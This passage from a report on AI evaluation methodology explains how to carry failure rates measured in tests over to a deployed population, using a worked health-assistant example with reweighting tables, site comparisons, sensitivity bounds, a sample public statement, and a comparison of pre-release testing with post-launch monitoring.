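If a developer records how experienced users are, learning appears as a change in the mix of new and experienced users. Suppose lay users' failure rate is 6% when they are new and 4% after six months. Once half of their conversations come from experienced users, the rate for all lay users is 5%. A developer who records only whether users are lay people will see the rate fall from 6% to 5% for no apparent reason. The average can also rise if new users arrive faster than existing ones learn.

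### Checking the answers less

When users trust a system more and check it less, the model's failure rate stays the same, but the rate of uncaught errors rises within each group. Suppose an update cuts the health assistant's errors with lay users from 2% to 1.6% of conversations, but those users come to trust it more and miss 90% of its errors instead of 70%. Uncaught errors would then rise from 1.4% to 1.44% of conversations.

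Experimental evidence suggests that trust often starts high instead of growing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers controlled how often the model argued for the correct answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they took the advice of a model with a good record 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong.

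Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did so 38% of the time. Reliance began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The experiments covered only five conversations, and the questions were hard for people to check. Users of a health assistant may be in a similar position, since they often never learn whether its advice was right, whereas a programmer learns that code is faulty as soon as it crashes.

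Longer studies give mixed evidence on whether people check AI output less over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that the use of AI on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in verifying the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. Falling confidence doesn't by itself show that people checked less. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems, in which case the drop in approvals would overstate the drop in checking.

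### Developers who won't work without AI

Habits can also change who is willing to take part in a test. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task (METR, 2026).

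Over time, more developers refused to join METR's study because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people.

The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit.

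Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, an average saving of 35%. If developers withhold half of the second kind from the study, the measured average falls to about 27%. Reweighting could correct this only if METR knew which tasks were of which kind and how many tasks developers had withheld. Developers who refuse to do any task without AI provide no comparison to reweight. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and tests in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks.

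### Where old conversations still worked

Users' reactions do not always make a forecast badly wrong. In OpenAI's replays, the changes in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, including any caused by users reacting to the new model, would have put no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues had predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 cases, and their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found none.

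This does not contradict the experiment with image generators. DALL-E 3 was a large advance on DALL-E 2, and Jahani and colleagues paid a bonus for the best results, so people had good reason to experiment. Someone who asks a chat assistant for a recipe has little reason to ask differently after an update. Rates per reply also do not capture persistence. A user who gets four refusals and then a harmful answer adds one failure to five replies, and the replay cannot show that all five came from one determined person's attempts.

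### When to reweight and when to test again

If only the mix of groups has changed (a covariate shift) and the test covered all of those groups, the developer can correct the transported failure rate by updating P*(z | do(m)) with fresh usage data. After any other change, the developer needs new test results.

| What changed after release | Repair |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of user or task became more or less common | Reweight the old results with the new shares |
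| Users word familiar requests differently | Replay recent conversations and score the replies |
| Users bring requests of a kind the test lacked | Collect and score those requests |
| Users became more skilled | Score new conversations, recording experience |
| Users retry until they succeed | Test sequences of attempts and count people |
| Users catch fewer errors | Repeat the test with people who have used the system for months |

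If usage is split into two groups, a shift in the mix changes the overall failure rate by the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' failure rates. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If those sessions failed 10 percentage points more often than the others, this shift would have lowered the overall failure rate by 1.4 points with no improvement in the model. On Claude's consumer service, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. If personal conversations failed 2 points more often than coursework, this shift would add only 0.14 points, which most developers could ignore.

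A developer can find out whether the system caused a change by giving the new version to a random half of its users first. Holidays and news affect both halves alike, as with the winter break that caused part of the fall in coursework, so a difference in what the two halves ask comes from the new version. The comparison also estimates P*(z | do(m)) directly, but only for the first weeks, so it misses habits that take months to form. It will understate the reaction if users in the two halves share prompts with each other.

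A new model, safeguard or tool is a reason to rerun the test at once, because it can change the failure rate in every group. Between such changes, the developer needs regular checks, since rates can vary widely while the same model is in use. Kireyev suggests measuring users' reactions again about every quarter. Each check should include some newly scored conversations from every important group.

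Most outside evaluators can't make these checks, because only the developer sees current traffic. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research institutions design their own studies of Claude usage and run them through a privacy-preserving tool. Similar access would let an outside evaluator estimate how the mix had shifted since a test. To score failures within each group, the evaluator would also need a grader it could check.

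## Which traits should an evaluator measure, and how should a rate be reported?

Checks after release are much easier if the developer has recorded the right traits from the start. Nobody can record everything, and every extra trait leaves fewer conversations in each group. An evaluator can choose the traits and calculate the rate in eight steps:

1. Name the target population and the failure.
2. Draw the selection diagram.
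3. List the traits that might change the failure rate.
4. Drop those that don't affect failure or don't differ between the populations.
5. Measure the rest in both populations.
6. Calculate the target rate.
7. Test the method on a population that played no part in the calculation.
8. Report the rate with the range of uncertainty that remains.

### Naming the target and drawing the diagram

Suppose the company plans to launch the health assistant to adults in the United States, in English and Spanish. The target population is their conversations with it in the first three months. A conversation fails if a panel of doctors judges any advice in it unsafe to follow, and the company counts refusals separately.

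A study can define failure carefully and still have no target population. In a physician-led test that Mukundan and colleagues describe, chatbots answered 222 patients' questions, and between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. They caution that the test does not estimate how often chatbots give unsafe answers in routine use.

The diagram is the earlier one with language added and an arrow from language to the prompt. The company puts S nodes at expertise, task and language, but none at the response, because it will test the exact version it releases. If the public version also passed urgent cases to a nurse, reweighting the test results could not correct for that. *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (2026) shows the same problem in simulated drug trials. Reweighting patients gave nearly unbiased results when later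 care was the same in both populations, but when it differed, the errors were five to six times the normal scatter between simulations.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) weights old cases to match the new population and, as a separate correction, rebuilds their input data to match the current product before running the model on them.

### Which traits can the company drop?

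Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use the term "prediction error modifier" for an effect modifier of a model's error. The company can apply the two tests in step 4 to its list:

| Trait | Affects unsafe advice? | Differs between panel and public? | Decision | Who holds the public's data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Yes | Yes | Measure | The developer, if it asks users |
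| Task type | Yes | Yes | Measure | The developer, in its logs |
| Language | Yes | Yes, the panel used only English | Measure, and test in Spanish | The developer, in its logs |
| Intent | Hardly, for this failure | Unknown | Drop | Nobody |
| Age | Yes | No, the company matched ages within each group | Drop | Public surveys |
| Handedness | No | Possibly | Drop | Not needed |

The company can leave out intent because a dangerous dose is dangerous whoever asks about it. People who mean harm may ask different questions, but if they account for 0.1% of conversations, they can change the overall rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the company wanted the rate of misuse failures, it would need to include intent, and since nobody can observe intent directly, it would have to report a bound for that rate.

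Age shows why the second test must look within groups. Suppose older people hold 40% of all conversations both on the panel and among the public, but their share of lay users' conversations is 25% on the panel and 50% among the public. If lay users meet failures 12% of the time when they are older and 4% when they are younger, their overall rate is 6% on the panel and 8% among the public. A company that compared only the two 40% figures would wrongly drop age. The company in the table can drop age because it recruited a panel that matches the public's ages among both specialists and lay users.

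Which traits matter also depends on the question. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) simulates an experiment in which programmers work with or without AI. In the simulation, experience changes how much AI helps them but has no other effect on the outcome. An evaluator would therefore need to know the programmers' experience to forecast the benefit of AI, but not to forecast how they would do without it.

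A small test can't show that a trait doesn't affect the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 4% and 6%, the company would need about 1,900 scored conversations in each group. If it has only 100 in each and finds no significant difference, it should keep the trait in its analysis or report a range.

Keeping too many traits is also a problem, because it can make the estimate less precise. Egami and Hartman (2019), in *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results*, reanalysed a trial of business grants for young people in Uganda. The trial recorded about 40 traits, but only eight of them also appeared in the survey of the wider population. Weighting on all eight raised the standard error of the estimated gain in working hours from 1.22 to 3.25, and those eight may not have been the right traits to use.

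Egami and Hartman instead look for a "separating set" of traits. Among people who share these traits, the treatment's effect is independent of who joined the trial. The trial must have recorded whatever determined who joined, but the survey of the wider population needs to record only the traits in the set.

The company could make a similar comparison if it recruited some panel members through a hospital's mailing list and the others through advertisements. If members with the same expertise and task encounter failures equally often whichever way they were recruited, the company has some evidence that it doesn't need to know which members of the public resemble people on the list.

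### Measuring the rest and calculating the rate

Before launch, the company has no logs from the public, but it can survey likely users, run a small pilot or use data that somebody else collected. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, applied their methods to lung cancer screening with a target population taken from a US national health survey. The company could likewise use a national survey to estimate the share of Spanish speakers, though a survey of residents would not show how often each group uses the assistant.

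An evaluator should ask panel members about their expertise before they use the assistant, because using it may change how they describe themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also tells researchers to collect such data before assigning anyone to a group.

The original panel supplies 2,000 scored conversations in English. Because it has none in Spanish, the company recruits Spanish-speaking lay users, who hold 1,000 more, and Spanish-speaking doctors score them. Suppose all the specialists write in English. The results are:

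| Conversation | Scored | Failures | Failure rate | Share of public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, symptoms | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Specialist, medicines | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 15% |
| Lay user, English, symptoms | 300 | 12 | 4% | 28% |
| Lay user, English, medicines | 100 | 12 | 12% | 28% |
| Lay user, Spanish, symptoms | 500 | 30 | 6% | 7% |
| Lay user, Spanish, medicines | 500 | 80 | 16% | 7% |

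Multiplying each rate by its share and adding up gives 6.3%, compared with 5.9% after adjusting for expertise and task alone.

The 6.3% rate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, and nearly all of it comes from the 100 English conversations in which lay users asked about medicines. That group makes up 5% of the panel but 28% of the public. If the company scores another 900 of these conversations and the rate stays at 12%, the margin falls to 0.9 points. A company can avoid this problem by estimating each group's share of the public before it recruits the panel.

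The mix of specialists and lay users can also change which version the company should release. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh warn of this problem when models are chosen using source data. Suppose the first version fails 1% of the time for specialists and 6% for lay users, while another fails 2% of the time for specialists and 4% for lay users. The second version fails more often on the panel (2.4% against 2.0%) but less often among the public, where 30% of users are specialists (3.4% against 4.5%).

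### Do several sites agree?

The company needs evidence that expertise, task and language are enough to carry a failure rate from one population to another. If they are, the failure rate within each group defined by those traits should be the same wherever the company measures it, and overall rates from different sites should agree once the company weights them to the same mix of groups.

Suppose it also tests the assistant in English at a pharmacy chain and a university health service. Each column on the right weights the sites to match the mix in the earlier two-task example, where 30% of users are specialists and each group asks equally often about symptoms and medicines.

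| Site | Unadjusted rate | Adjusted for expertise | Adjusted for expertise and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Pharmacy chain | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| University health service | 5.1% | 4.2% | 5.9% |

Adjusting for expertise alone leaves a gap of three points between the pharmacy and the university, because pharmacy customers mostly ask about medicines. Adjusting for the task as well removes the gap. Real results would vary around 5.9% by chance, so the company should compare any remaining gap with the margins of error. It can also test the adjustment on a site it has held out. For the pharmacy, the panel's group rates and the pharmacy's mix of users and tasks give a forecast of 8.2%, which the company should write down before anyone scores the pharmacy's conversations.

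If results still differ between sites, a trait may be missing, or the sites may have used different settings or graders. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. On one benchmark, the model QwQ-32B scored 76.4 according to one source and 12.0 according to another. The company should therefore use the same product and graders at every site before it looks for a missing trait.

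Agreement among the sites is weaker evidence than disagreement. All three recruit people who know they are in a test, so the comparison can't show what happens when people use the assistant alone at home. The sites should differ in whatever the company suspects it has missed.

The assumption behind the calculation can't be tested without scored conversations from the target itself, as Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) point out in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*. They propose a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the estimate changes if the assumption is wrong. For example, if use at home raised the odds of failure by half in all six groups, the company's 6.3% would become 9.0%.

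### What to publish

The tests left out questions about pregnancy, which make up 3% of the public's conversations, so the 6.3% describes only the other 97%. With its margin of error, it runs from 5.4% to 7.2%. The bound for all conversations therefore runs from 0.97 × 5.4% = 5.2% to 0.97 × 7.2% + 3% = 10.0%. The company could then publish a statement such as this:

> We estimate that this version of the assistant gives unsafe advice in 6.3% of conversations with US adults, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Doctors scored 3,900 test conversations in English and Spanish. The estimate assumes that people at home get unsafe advice as often as test users with the same expertise, language and type of question. We did not test questions about pregnancy. If we include them, the rate could be between 5.2% and 10.0%. We will repeat the tests if we change the model, the search tool or the safeguards.

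The company should also publish the table of groups, so that readers can calculate the rate for their own target populations. For example, a Spanish-language clinic whose patients are all lay users and ask about medicines 60% of the time would calculate a failure rate of 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 16% = 12%, nearly double the headline rate.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes the simpler remedy of having benchmark publishers add a score weighted for each of a few standard environments. HELM scores models on many scenarios, so its publishers would need to know how often each scenario occurs in use and how much is at stake in it. Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two models' answers, would need weights for a population other than its own visitors. These scores would help readers who cannot do the weighting themselves, but a table of group rates also works for environments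 the publisher did not think of.

### What current guidance requires

Four recent proposals cover parts of this procedure. They differ mainly in whether they require evaluators to measure modifiers or only to describe the limits of a result.

| Proposal | Modifiers | Target population | Where the evidence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for randomized trials | Measure AI literacy and domain expertise, and choose subgroups in advance | Define it and compare the sample with it | Say where the result should not apply |
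| Evaluation Cards | Subgroup results are on the checklist, but the platform has no fields for users' expertise or intent | Say which populations are missing | List limitations and out-of-scope uses |
| Evaluation contract | None by name | Define the deployment conditions and the number of opportunities to fail | Limit the claim to those conditions |
| Validity Case | Test relevant groups and settings, including actual users | Justify the comparison population | Narrow, withhold or suspend use |

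The guidelines for randomized trials are the most specific about effect modifiers. They estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself, and they advise researchers to report when their study is too small for that test. They also include a template for a claim that names the population, comparison and study period, and states that wider use needs more evidence.

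One guideline recommends screening participants with language proficiency tests. Screening reduces noise, but it could also exclude the people for whom a model fails most often, and weighting could not correct for their absence. The guidelines cover experiments on people, not benchmarks, and nobody has yet tested them systematically in practice.

Evaluation Cards are a format and public website that combine scores from many sources. The broad checklist behind them covers whether a result carries over to other contexts. But the website draws on what evaluators have already published, and its fields mostly describe the benchmark, including its languages, tasks and limitations, so a reader is likely to find only a caveat about whether a result carries over. Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation their format covers. Evaluators could use the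 cards' level for splits, the parts of a benchmark with separate scores, to publish a failure rate for each group.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, propose the "evaluation contract" for comparing deployed systems, with self-driving cars as their example. Before making a comparison, an evaluator specifies five things:

- the ability in question
- the opportunities for failure
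- the conditions of use
- how events enter the data
- who controls the data

The contract would stop a company from comparing raw failure counts between two assistants with different users. It does not require a failure rate for each group, so an evaluator who finds that the users differ would know the comparison is unfair but not how to correct it.

Mukundan and colleagues' "Validity Case" is a written justification for relying on an AI system's output in a particular decision. They propose that regulators require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence for each. Their proposal also has the strictest consequences. An institution may permit only the uses the evidence covers, and if an assumption proves false, it must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. A new model, patient population or workflow requires a new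 review.

None of the four explains how to combine group-specific rates with the target's mix. The trial guidelines come closest, since they mention "transport analyses" as one way to extend a result to a new context. An evaluator could follow all four and still publish 2.0% with a warning that results may vary, even though the data to calculate 6.3% were available.

### Should developers just monitor each deployment?

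Some researchers would put less effort into forecasts and more into checking systems in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that pre-release tests cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social and technical settings, and that auditing should cover the system's whole life.

Once the assistant is in use, direct monitoring is better for failures that are frequent and that graders can see in the logs. The company could score 3,000 random public conversations and measure a 6.3% failure rate with a margin of 0.9 points, the same margin that took 3,900 conversations before launch. Monitoring would need no diagram and no assumption that people behave at home as they do in a test, and it could include pregnancy questions, which the tests left out.

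To monitor failures, a company has to score a random sample of conversations, because unsolicited user reports can mislead it. Suppose users have a million conversations with an assistant, and 63,000 of them contain unsafe advice. If users notice 30% of those and complain about 1% of the ones they notice, the company receives 189 complaints. If users come to trust the assistant and notice only 10%, complaints fall to 63 while the failure rate stays the same.

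California's reports on self-driving cars have a similar weakness. Companies report how often the automated system disengages during road tests, but they choose their own vehicles and routes, so the figures depend on the test conditions as well as the cars.

Monitoring also can't inform the decision to launch, because it depends on people having already used the product. A pilot partly solves this problem, but the company still has to extrapolate from the pilot's result to the wider public.

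Rare harms are hard to measure even after launch. According to Lin and colleagues, showing a difference in severe crashes between self-driving cars and human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles, but a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers covered 7.14 million. An AI assistant's logs also miss most injuries, because they usually happen after the conversation ends.

Transport can help measure a rare failure when the evaluator knows where it occurs. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose in 1% of conversations about injectable drugs, and these conversations make up 0.1% of traffic. The overall rate is then one in 100,000, and a random sample of 300,000 conversations would contain about three cases. The evaluator could instead test 2,000 conversations about injectable drugs, find about 20 failures, and multiply the 1% failure rate by the 0.1% share of traffic to estimate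 the overall rate.

The result covers only that route to harm. If 2,000 conversations on other subjects contained no dangerous doses, the upper limit on the rate for those subjects would still be 0.15%, or 150 in 100,000. Neither method can rule out other causes of an extremely rare harm.

Outside evaluators usually can't monitor at all. Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, in which the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. For example, Waymo's mileage records allowed a comparison that wasn't possible with public crash databases.

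With transport, an outside evaluator can recruit the users, run the tests and score the answers, while the developer supplies only the share of the public in each group. In the health example, those shares are six percentages, which don't reveal anyone's conversations. The developer could still misreport them, so an auditor should be able to check them against a sample of the logs.

The two methods also support each other. Monitoring may show that the rate has risen without showing why, and finding root causes is among the difficulties that *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists most often. If the company forecasts 6.3% before launch and then measures 8%, it can compare each group's share and failure rate with those in the table. It might find that Spanish conversations have doubled, or that the AI fails more often on lay users' questions about medicines than it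 did in the tests.

This comparison requires the company to record expertise, task and language from the first day. Lin and colleagues warn that such information may be impossible to recover later.
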